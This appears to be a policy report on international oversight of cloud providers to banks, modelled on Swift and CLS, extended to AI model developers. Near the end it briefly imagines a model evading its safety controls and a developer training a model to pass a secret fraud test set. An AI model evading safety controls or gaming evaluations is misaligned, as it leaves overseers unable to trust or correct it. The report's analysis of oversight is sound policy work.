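Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle now have financial overseers in both the EU and the UK, and American regulators can examine their services to banks. No single group brings these authorities together the way the Oversight Group does for Swift. Copying the Swift arrangement would probably fail, because large cloud companies lack most of the features that made Swift willing to cooperate. A looser group, whose members shared information but each used their own powers, would be much easier to set up, and the EU and the UK have already agreed on a small version.

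### Who has proposed an international group

*Managing cloud risk* (Koh and Prenio, 2023), written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, makes the most detailed proposal. It describes an informal and a formal kind of group. In the informal kind, financial authorities would meet regularly to discuss particular providers, exchange good practice and sometimes run joint exercises, and the providers could attend. Singapore's central bank, where Koh worked, had set up a group like this for Asian authorities earlier that year.

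A formal group would oversee a single provider. Its members would come from countries where the provider is critical and is allowed to serve banks from data centres abroad. They would agree on standards similar to Annex F, which closely resembles the overseers' expectations for Swift. They could also require the provider to take part in cross-border tests. Koh and Prenio name Swift and CLS, the currency settlement system, as possible models but do not examine how closely a cloud company resembles either.

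Koh and Prenio also expect a formal group to impose binding measures, which Swift's overseers could not do in 2023. The group's power to do so would have to come from its members' own laws, and they acknowledge that members would need legal authority over cloud providers. This condition is easier to meet now because DORA and the British rules have taken effect since they wrote.

Koh and Prenio suggest starting with regional groups, each responsible for the data centres that serve a particular set of countries. This would help with a flood or a power cut, but would be less useful against a faulty software update that spread through a provider's shared systems to several continents.

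International standard-setters have become more interested in the idea, but remain cautious. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from the largest economies, saw no immediate risk to financial stability from cloud services. In its December 2023 toolkit, the FSB suggested that authorities could share information about providers that several of them consider critical, and cited Swift as an existing example of cooperative oversight. Joint examinations might follow under new agreements.

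The FSB would also let cybersecurity and data protection authorities take part where appropriate. This would improve on the Swift arrangement, which gave privacy authorities no role when the US Treasury asked for data.

The financial industry also supports cooperation, but asks for less. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2022), which lobbies for large banks and other financial firms, called for harmonised rules and joint exercises. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supports the FSB's work towards a more harmonised approach. Scott, Gulliver and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud Adoption in the Financial Sector and Concentration Risk*, recommended information sharing and coordination, and AWS helps fund their research programme. A company that gets similar questions from many countries would prefer to answer them once, so its support for harmonised rules is weak evidence that it would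 accept orders from an international group.

### How a cloud company differs from Swift

The Swift directors who hear the overseers' criticism mostly come from banks that own Swift and would suffer in an outage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google belong to investors, most of whom have no special interest in the safety of payments. This difference strongly affects how well overseers can persuade a company to act. If they asked a cloud company for an expensive backup system, it would weigh the cost against the business it might otherwise lose, and would have little reason to count the losses of people who are not its customers. Competition gives it some reason to be reliable, because its customers can leave more easily than Swift's can.

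Swift works almost entirely for finance, while a cloud company may serve a whole economy. The three largest providers do not publish finance's share of their cloud revenue, so it is hard to tell how much they would lose by displeasing financial regulators. The best figures instead show how many financial firms use the cloud. In a 2021 survey by Google Cloud and the Harris Poll, which Koh and Prenio cite, 83% of 1,300 financial firms used some form of public cloud, but the survey counted a firm that ran one minor system there the same as one that ran nearly everything there.

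Cloud companies also serve many customers outside finance, which limits what financial authorities can reasonably ask of them. Swift's overseers can examine the whole company, but a change that helps banks might inconvenience a cloud company's other customers. Koh and Prenio therefore think a country's technology authority may be better placed than its central bank to oversee cloud companies. A group with both authorities from each country would have more expertise but would find it harder to agree.

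The overseers' five short expectations are enough for Swift because it provides a few closely related services in much the same way to all its users. A cloud company sells hundreds of services, and each bank combines them differently. When a bank rents servers, the provider secures the buildings, machines and network, but the bank has to update the operating system, configure the firewall and decide who gets access. Whether a provider is safe to use can therefore vary from bank to bank, depending on how each one sets up its services.

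Swift had a similar problem with its customers' computers and responded with one set of security rules for all customers. A cloud company would find it harder to write a single set of rules, because a trading system and a mobile app need different protection. An international group could assess the provider's part of the work, but national supervisors would still have to check how each bank used the service.

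The central banks that oversee Swift deal with only one company, but the cloud market has several large providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had almost two thirds of the world market in early 2023, according to figures in Koh and Prenio's paper. A separate oversight group for each company would be closest to the Swift model, but it might miss a risk that involves all three.

In *Cloud Computing and Financial Stability*, Remolina Leon similarly argues that the EU and UK regimes aim to make each provider more resilient but pay too little attention to how banks with similar systems may react to the same outage. For example, if hundreds of banks tried to move their work from Amazon to Microsoft in the same hour, Microsoft might not have enough spare capacity. Remolina Leon proposes mapping dependencies across the whole financial system and requiring critical providers to keep capacity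 in reserve. These proposals are for better regulation, not an international group, but they are a good reason for any such group to cover all the largest providers together.

A combined group could also compare how quickly the companies recover from similar failures. Swift's overseers have never been able to make such a comparison because Swift has no equivalent.

Belgium's small size probably made it easier for other central banks to accept its lead in overseeing Swift, and Belgium was willing to pass the law that the overseers wanted. Congress would have to pass a similar law for an American cloud company, and the United States has much more to lose if rules designed partly by foreigners make its largest technology companies less competitive.

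Swift responded to the US Treasury's data requests by keeping messages between European banks out of the United States. American jurisdiction would also make that response harder for cloud providers to repeat. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad, so storing the data in Frankfurt would not by itself give the same protection.

Cloud providers are easier to replace than Swift in one respect, because a bank can change provider without asking any other bank to move. A bank that leaves Swift loses its usual connection to thousands of other banks. Changing cloud provider is still slow and risky. Using several providers also adds cost and complexity, and the GFMA warns that this can make a bank less resilient overall.

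Agreement among national authorities matters less for the cloud than it did for Swift. No authority could credibly threaten to move its banks off Swift, so the overseers relied on making recommendations they all supported. A national supervisor can stop a bank from moving new systems to a cloud provider without waiting for authorities in other countries to agree.

### CLS and American leadership

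CLS is a useful second precedent because an American authority leads its oversight. CLS (2025) reports that it settled an average of $7.9 trillion a day in eighteen currencies in the first half of 2025. Like Swift, it belongs to the industry that uses it. David Puth, then its chief executive, wrote that many of the largest participants in the currency market owned it.

The Oversight Committee for CLS has 23 members, according to CLS's *Oversight Committee*. They represent the eighteen currencies that CLS settles, with five extra seats for central banks in the euro area. The committee is nearly twice as large as the group of twelve that takes decisions on Swift, so a large group can evidently work together for a long time. The committee's rules are public, unlike the memoranda for Swift.

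Under the Federal Reserve's *Protocol for the Cooperative Oversight Arrangement of CLS* (2015), CLS must give the Federal Reserve at least 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect its risks, and the Federal Reserve then informs the committee. If the change needs the Federal Reserve's formal approval, the Federal Reserve asks each central bank whether it objects, and treats silence as no objection. The central banks try to reach consensus, and officials can refer a disagreement to their governors. If the governors cannot agree either, each central bank can act under its own powers.

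The Federal Reserve will not let CLS settle a new currency if the central bank that issues it objects. For other changes, the Federal Reserve must consult foreign central banks but makes the final decision.

The protocol also gives foreign central banks access to some findings by American supervisors, including an annual assessment of CLS and individual examination reports. American secrecy rules therefore do not rule out shared oversight. A central bank may also pass confidential information from another member to its country's bank regulator if the regulator agrees to protect it, though this standing permission does not cover information from American supervisors. These terms are still clearer than the published ones for Swift, which do not provide for separate bank supervisors.

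But the Federal Reserve can offer all this because it chartered and supervises CLS Bank. A cloud company doesn't need a Federal Reserve charter, and the Bank Service Company Act covers only certain services it performs for banks. The Federal Reserve could examine those services and perhaps share the results, but it could not delay a new cloud product for 60 days while 22 other central banks studied it.

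Foreign central banks also have unusually strong leverage over CLS, because each holds an account for CLS in its own currency and can restrict or close it. Without that account, CLS could hardly settle the currency. The nearest equivalent for a cloud company would be to order local banks to stop using it, which would hurt the banks as well as the provider. CLS therefore shows that the United States will share oversight with other countries when it already supervises the company and the company needs those countries' consent, but neither condition fully applies to a hyperscaler.

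### The case for one group

An international group could prevent a lot of repeated work. In a 2023 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, which Koh and Prenio cite, half of financial firms had coordinated more than five audit requests from regulators with their cloud providers, and 15% had handled more than 15. If authorities agreed on common questions about software updates, backups and suppliers, a provider could answer them once. Its engineers would have more time to fix problems, and authorities could compare answers.

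Pooled expertise may be even more valuable. Few financial authorities can afford a full team of cloud engineers, and those few must compete with the cloud companies to hire them. Small countries also have the most difficulty inspecting what they depend on. Koh and Prenio counted only 36 jurisdictions that hosted a group of data centres belonging to any of the three largest providers. Supervisors elsewhere would have to travel abroad to inspect the data centres their banks relied on.

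The best argument for a single international group is that findings about a provider apply in more than one country. If British regulators discovered that a provider could not restore its login system from backups, banks in Frankfurt and Singapore might have the same problem. Under purely national oversight, their supervisors might find out a year later, or during the next outage. Sharing the finding would take almost no work compared with discovering it again.

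Banks would benefit too, but Koh and Prenio warn that they might leave the checking to the authorities. A group should therefore share its findings with national supervisors, who can ask each bank how it has responded, and banks should remain responsible for their own systems.

### Objections and possible replies

Such a group would mainly supply evidence, and national laws would compel companies to act on it. The group's recommendations might have little force on their own because a cloud company, unlike Swift, does not belong to its customers, and its managers have not spent decades working with the same central bankers. But the group's members already have national powers that Swift's overseers lacked. British regulators could turn a shared finding into a binding direction, and the EBA could issue a recommendation and name a company that refused it.

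A veto by the home state is harder to deal with. The EU's inspectors cannot visit a data centre in Virginia if the American authorities object, and an American lead overseer could decide how much the others learned. Foreign authorities could get some information from local subsidiaries, and CLS is evidence that American supervisors do share sensitive reports. But the Federal Reserve shares them under its own procedures, so its partners would still depend on its goodwill.

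Senior risk managers at three large global banks said they wanted American regulators to oversee cloud providers directly, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks call for direct oversight of cloud providers by US regulators*. These managers cannot speak for the whole industry, but American regulators would find it easier to lead an international group if the banks they supervise supported the work.

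Secrecy would be a bigger problem than at Swift. The same cloud company may store records for hospitals, police forces and armies, so a leaked report on its weaknesses could endanger much more than finance. The company would have good reason to refuse to cooperate if the report might reach a hostile government. Strict membership rules would help. The EU agencies assessed the UK's secrecy rules as equivalent to their own before signing their agreement with the British regulators. But strict membership rules would exclude some of the countries that most need outside help because they have few experts and no local data centres.

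Governments also compete over cloud computing, which they never did over Swift. US officials might see a costly European demand on Amazon as help for European providers, even if the technical reasons were sound. The Swift overseers kept working together during the 2018 dispute over Iran, partly because they stayed out of it. A cloud group could similarly confine itself to resilience and apply the same tests to European companies. SAP, Orange and Deutsche Telekom are already on the EU's list, which makes equal treatment easier to demonstrate. These steps would not stop a government from using the group's findings in a trade dispute.

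Official attention may also make a provider look safer than it is. The GFMA warned in 2022 that banks might treat designation as a "mark of quality" and move even more of their business to the designated companies. Remolina Leon describes a similar "halo effect". An international group of central banks could make this worse, especially if customers assumed governments would not let an overseen company fail.

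Authorities can state that oversight is not a certificate, as Swift and the FCA already do, but a disclaimer may not change what banks do. EU agencies could check whether designated providers gained business after the first list in November 2025, because they collect registers of financial firms' technology contracts. If those providers did gain business, the agencies would still have to separate the effect of the list from ordinary growth, for example by comparing them with similar companies that narrowly missed designation.

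### A group that only shares information

The least demanding version would create no new legal powers and have no lead overseer. It could start with the EU agencies, the British regulators and the three American banking agencies, and cover the companies on both the EU and UK lists. Other countries could join if they could protect shared information and had either relevant powers or banks that relied heavily on these companies.

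The January 2026 agreement between EU and UK authorities is a working model for an international oversight group. The Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026) states that one of the agreement's aims is to reduce duplication for providers. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight*, each side will use best endeavours to give the other any information that matters to its oversight of a company they have both designated. This includes information the other side has not requested, which is important because an authority cannot ask about a fault it does not know about.

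The authorities also tell each other when a company is not following an EU recommendation or when British regulators open a formal investigation. They give at least three weeks' notice of an inspection in the other's territory, or six if it is not urgent. If the EU agencies want to inspect a shared provider in the UK and the provider consents, they can proceed as if the British regulators have no objection when they get no reply within 15 business days. The memorandum has no matching rule for British inspections in the EU. The EU agencies agree only to acknowledge the notice within 15 business days if practicable.

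A wider group could add a common yearly questionnaire. Providers would answer it once and agree in advance that members could share the answers, which would avoid many disputes over confidentiality. The members could also divide up the detailed reviews and exchange the results. For example, the British regulators could examine recovery from backups one year while the EBA examined suppliers. The group could also run a joint exercise simulating a provider's failure on several continents at once.

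Suppose a faulty update in Virginia disabled logins at banks in Frankfurt, London and New York. British regulators could send the provider's first report to the whole group, and the American agencies could add any earlier criticism of how it tested its updates. The members could send a short notice to central banks outside the group, including those in Dhaka and Lagos, without revealing technical details. Each member would still decide what to tell its own banks.

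This arrangement would be fragile. The EU–UK memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can refuse to cooperate if a request is too burdensome or against its public interest. It can also end on 30 days' notice, according to JD Supra's *ESAs and UK Regulators Sign Memorandum of Understanding on Cross Border Oversight*. But the freedom to leave also makes such an agreement easier to join, especially for American agencies that would not want foreign authorities to vote on their decisions.

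American participation would matter most, but there seems to be no comparable public agreement between the American agencies and either the EU or the UK. Joining would benefit the American agencies because European and British authorities already have powers over American cloud companies and will use them whether or not the United States takes part. The Americans would learn about foreign findings earlier and could object to conflicting demands before a company received them. If they stayed out, the other authorities could still share what they learned from local subsidiaries, but would know much less about the companies' headquarters and the systems run from there.

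## Could the same method apply to AI model developers?

Financial authorities in the EU and the UK already oversee Google because of its cloud business. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, supply AI models to many financial firms but are not on the EU or UK list of overseen providers. Authorities could probably add them under existing law. The harder problem is that this law is mainly designed for service outages, while a model can do damage when it is running normally.

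### How much finance depends on a few developers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of the financial firms it surveyed had built internal workflows on outside foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI train. OpenAI had the widest reach, with 76% of firms using its models, followed by Google with 57%, Anthropic with 35% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 15%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many firms use more than one developer. This gives a firm some protection if one developer fails, but a bank that writes software with one model and reviews loans with another may not be able to swap them at short notice.

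These figures count users, so a bank that tried a chatbot in one office counts as much as a bank that uses one to review loans. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is more informative about important uses. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only about 7% of all reported systems had this rating, so fewer than 4% were both highly material and supplied from outside. The suppliers aren't always model developers, and a system that a bank builds itself may still run on OpenAI's model.

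The market for models was less concentrated than the cloud market when the two authorities last published a comparison. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, compared with 73% for cloud providers. The gap may have changed in the two years since.

Banks use AI for credit risk, document processing, fraud detection and internal controls, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Much of this is older machine learning, which a bank can train on its own records without a developer such as OpenAI, and banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that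 firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The case for overseeing developers therefore depends more on how banks are likely to use AI in future than on how they use it now. Banks also seem to expect the risks to grow. In the 2026 survey, 40% of firms rated critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

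A bank can buy access to a model from its developer, through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or inside another supplier's software. The route affects what overseers can learn, and it is unclear how much business takes each one. If a bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon, the EBA and the British regulators can question Amazon about the servers, but Amazon did not train the model and may not know why the model's answers have changed. If the model is inside fraud-detection software, the bank may not know which model it is using. In the 2026 survey, only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that the FSB also found these dependencies hard to monitor, partly for lack of data.

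### Who can oversee a developer now

Breeden wrote that an AI company "could be designated" as a critical third party in the UK if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. By early December, the Treasury had not designated a specialist AI developer, although the Treasury Committee had called for it to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. Wraight reported that the government expects the list of critical third parties to stay short. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but being on the list for cloud services does not by itself bring those models under the regulators' rules.

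DORA covers digital services that a company supplies to financial firms on an ongoing basis. Paid access to a model on the developer's servers seems to fit this description, so the EU agencies could designate OpenAI or Anthropic if enough important banks came to rely on this access. A model that a bank downloads and runs on its own computers fits less well. A developer willing to accept the extra scrutiny could also ask to be designated. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that European regulators were considering direct supervision of AI. In the United States, bank regulators would first have to show that a law written for cheque sorting and bookkeeping covers the developer's work.

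Some officials want to go beyond financial oversight. In July 2026, Sheldon Mills of the FCA said the UK should review whether general-purpose models need regulation because they influence people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). He was partly concerned about customers who ask a chatbot for advice, a use that may not involve a bank.

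Internationally, authorities have mostly asked others to act. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers warning that advanced AI could make cyberattacks worse. He asked governments to support the safe release of models and asked financial firms to prepare for recovery. The FSB was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its draft practices from June are voluntary options for financial firms, not an international standard. The Bank of England will also include threats from advanced AI in a 2027 stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but the test examines how financial firms would cope.

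A group modelled on Swift's overseers would add a standing relationship between several central banks and one developer. The closest thing in the UK is the AI Consortium, in which the Bank of England and the FCA discuss AI with industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February list attendees from Amazon and Microsoft, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. By contrast, Swift's overseers regularly meet the people who run the company.

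### Testing agreements and the EU AI Act

Government AI institutes have come closer to such a relationship than central banks have. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, and the Bank of England works with it to understand the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability.

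Voluntary testing resembles the moral suasion that central banks used with Swift before 2025. A testing institute has access because the company allows it, and it cannot order the company to delay or change a model. Swift's overseers learned a lot about how the company made decisions, while a testing institute learns more about a particular model, especially whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A model could pass those tests and still be bad at recognising stolen money.

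Persuasion worked on Swift partly because its most important customers had regulators who expected them to use a sound provider. An AI developer faces some of this pressure from banks, but it also sells to software companies, schools and the general public, who have no such regulators. A voluntary agreement with a developer therefore depends more on the company's interests and on the threat of legislation.

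That threat has become more real in Britain. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the discretion this would give the government as very broad. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have moved from voluntary testing to legal powers within a few years, whereas Swift's overseers took 27 years to make the same move.

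The EU took the legal route earlier. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build products on them. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties. Under the Act as adopted, from August 2026 it can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

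Like the AI Act, the Belgian law on Swift uses a numerical threshold to identify important companies. But it gives the NBB a say over their boards, capital, outsourcing and strategy, while the AI Act mostly does not regulate a developer's internal organisation. The overseers had also dealt with Swift for decades before the law, and had learned from this what to put in it. The Commission received its powers while it was still getting to know the developers.

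The Act is also a poor fit for some financial problems. It treats AI that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk and subject to strict rules, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a fraud detector that became somewhat worse might never meet that definition.

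### A model update at forty banks

Suppose forty banks in several countries use the same general-purpose model to help screen payments for fraud. The model scores each payment's risk using the payment details and the customer's recent history, and the bank holds any payment with a high score. The developer then replaces the model with a new version that is better at most tasks. For reasons the developer's engineers have not noticed, the new version gives lower scores to payments into recently opened accounts, which thieves often use.

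The banks together screen 10 million payments a day, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The old version caught 90% of the frauds and held 0.5% of the honest payments. The new one catches 80% and holds 0.4%. The banks now miss 2,000 frauds a day instead of 1,000, but they hold about 10,000 fewer honest payments.

This would look like good news to the staff of any one bank. Alerts have fallen by almost a fifth, fewer customers complain, and the system has stayed online. The average bank misses 25 more frauds a day, but it may learn of them only when the victims check their accounts, and it could easily mistake the increase for a temporary rise in fraud.

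The shared model also weakens a second check, since the recipient's bank may screen the payment too. If the two banks used unrelated models that each missed 20% of frauds, about 4% would get past both. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at both banks, the figure could be close to 20%. A thief who discovers the weakness at one bank can also use it at the other 39.

These numbers are invented, and most banks probably do not yet rely this heavily on general-purpose models for fraud screening. The sudden update is more realistic. Members of the AI Consortium said that suppliers often change their systems at short notice and that firms have limited control over these changes, which members saw as a possible source of correlated risk. Developers commonly let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, so a careful bank could avoid the Monday change. But the developer eventually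 retires each version, and customers who have put off the change then have to move at around the same time. A bank that gets the model inside another company's software may be unable to choose the version.

### What the five expectations would catch

Of the five High-Level Expectations for Swift, the one on technology planning would help most before the update. Overseers examined Swift's message translation service before its launch, and they could similarly ask a developer how it tests new versions on financial tasks, whether it releases them gradually and how fast it can restore the old one. Swift supported both its old and new formats for more than two and a half years. Even six months of overlap between two versions of a model would give banks time to compare them.

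The developer can't test everything itself, though. Engineers can check whether a translated message still has the right amount and account number. To check a fraud score, they need to know which payments later turned out to be fraudulent, and the banks have that information.

This makes communication with users just as important. If the developer gave a month's notice and kept both versions running, each bank could test the new one on last year's payments. The bank would probably notice the missed frauds quickly, because it already knows which payments were fraudulent. Overseers could reasonably press for this defence first because it is cheap, but it depends on banks running the tests. A notice that the new model is better at most tasks would not lead a busy bank to check its results on recently opened accounts, and the developer cannot warn customers about a change it has not found.

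Risk management would help less. Overseers would expect the developer to identify how its service could harm the financial system, but it might not know if forty banks used its model for fraud screening, particularly if they got it through a cloud company. Overseers could ask the developer to find out. DORA already gathers this kind of information from the other side, by requiring banks to keep registers of their contracts with technology providers.

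The expectations on information security and reliability would miss the problem, because nobody broke in or altered any data and the service was available all day. The newer laws have a similar gap. Under the Belgian law, even a brief interruption at Swift counts as a major incident, but this update would not interrupt anything. The British regime covers "failure" or "disruption". A regulator could argue that a fraud detector that has become worse has partly failed, but the developer could reply that its model had improved overall and that it never promised a particular score.

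None of the five expectations deals directly with correlated errors, because they all concern how well one provider does its job. In this case the provider might have met every expectation, and much of the danger would still come from forty banks having chosen the same model. Bank supervisors are better placed to see this, since they know what each bank uses. They could ask large banks to adopt a new version on different dates, so that the first few would find problems before the rest switched. Central banks could also collect past fraud cases and test each new version on them. They would have to keep the cases secret, or a developer could train its model to pass.

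Swift is supposed to deliver a message exactly as the bank wrote it, so its overseers never needed such a collection. They also have no separate group for bank supervisors. If central banks copied the arrangement exactly for an AI developer, they would leave out some of the people most likely to notice forty banks making the same mistake.

### Faster change, open weights and scarce expertise

Developers replace their models so often that a yearly self-assessment like Swift's could describe a model that banks no longer use. It would make more sense for overseers to examine how a developer tests and releases models in general, then look closely at a few releases. Approving each release, as the NBB does with Swift's strategic decisions, could take two months. During that time, banks would use an older model, perhaps with known security flaws, while attackers used the new one.

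Some banks can avoid a developer's updates by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A bank can then keep the same version for as long as it likes, and it won't lose the service if the developer goes bankrupt. In these respects, it depends much less on its supplier than a bank that uses Swift or a cloud company. But it has to maintain the model itself, and banks that download the same model may still make the same mistakes.

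Open weights also weaken the overseers' position. A developer that has published a model may have no contract with the banks that use it and no continuing service to inspect. If the expectations became expensive for OpenAI to meet, some banks might switch to a free model from a company that has no contact with the overseers. The authorities would then have to rely on bank supervisors again. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also listed the growing sophistication of open-weight models among the developments that make cyber risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. This danger exists even if no bank uses the models.

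Central banks would also need new kinds of specialists. Few financial authorities have people who can evaluate an advanced model, and in the Cambridge survey 24% of regulators did not use any foundation models themselves. Working with a testing institute, as the Bank of England does, is a sensible way to narrow the gap, but it will not close it, because even developers do not fully understand their models. The same report mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups.

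The most serious risks from these models may have little to do with banking. Central banks have no mandate to decide whether a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is safe to release. They have an interest in models that could help someone attack a bank, but Bailey's letter left the rules on release to governments. According to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*, he argued that many countries lack the necessary protocols for this.

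The central banks that oversee Swift stayed silent about the US Treasury's demands for its data. Overseers of an AI developer could learn of something much more urgent, such as an internal report that a model had evaded its safety controls. A narrow remit would still be reasonable, but the overseers should agree with the developer at the start which kinds of information they will pass on, and to whom. The developer might tell them less as a result, but that is probably a smaller drawback than leaving central banks to decide in secret whether to warn anyone.

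### A useful start or the wrong instrument

Supporters of financial oversight can point out that much of it would need no new law. The UK can already designate an AI company if its services matter enough to the financial system, and the EU probably can too. Financial authorities know how to ask about testing, suppliers and recovery, and banks have to answer their questions. If a developer gave banks longer notice of updates, it might well offer the same terms to hospitals and shops. Experience with this oversight could also help legislators, as it did in Belgium.

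Sceptics can reply that designation covers services to financial firms, while the greatest dangers may come from what a model can do and who gets hold of it. A developer could satisfy every financial overseer and still release a model that helps criminals attack those firms. Oversight might also do harm if governments used it as an excuse to delay broader rules.

Nothing in Swift's history suggests that central banks could judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, so the sceptics are right on that point. But this is a weak argument against overseeing the services that developers sell to banks. Somebody should check whether forty banks can go back to last month's model, and an AI institute that tests for weapons risks will not do that.

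When to designate a developer is harder to settle. If Breeden's assessment from April still holds, banks could lose their AI models for a few days without endangering the financial system, and designating a developer now would impose burdens with little immediate benefit. But if central banks wait, they would start learning about the company only after banks had come to depend on it. They could begin with regular meetings and voluntary notice of major updates, then designate the developer once several large banks could no longer carry out a critical task without it. To do this, central banks would need to know which models banks use and for what, including models built into other companies' software.
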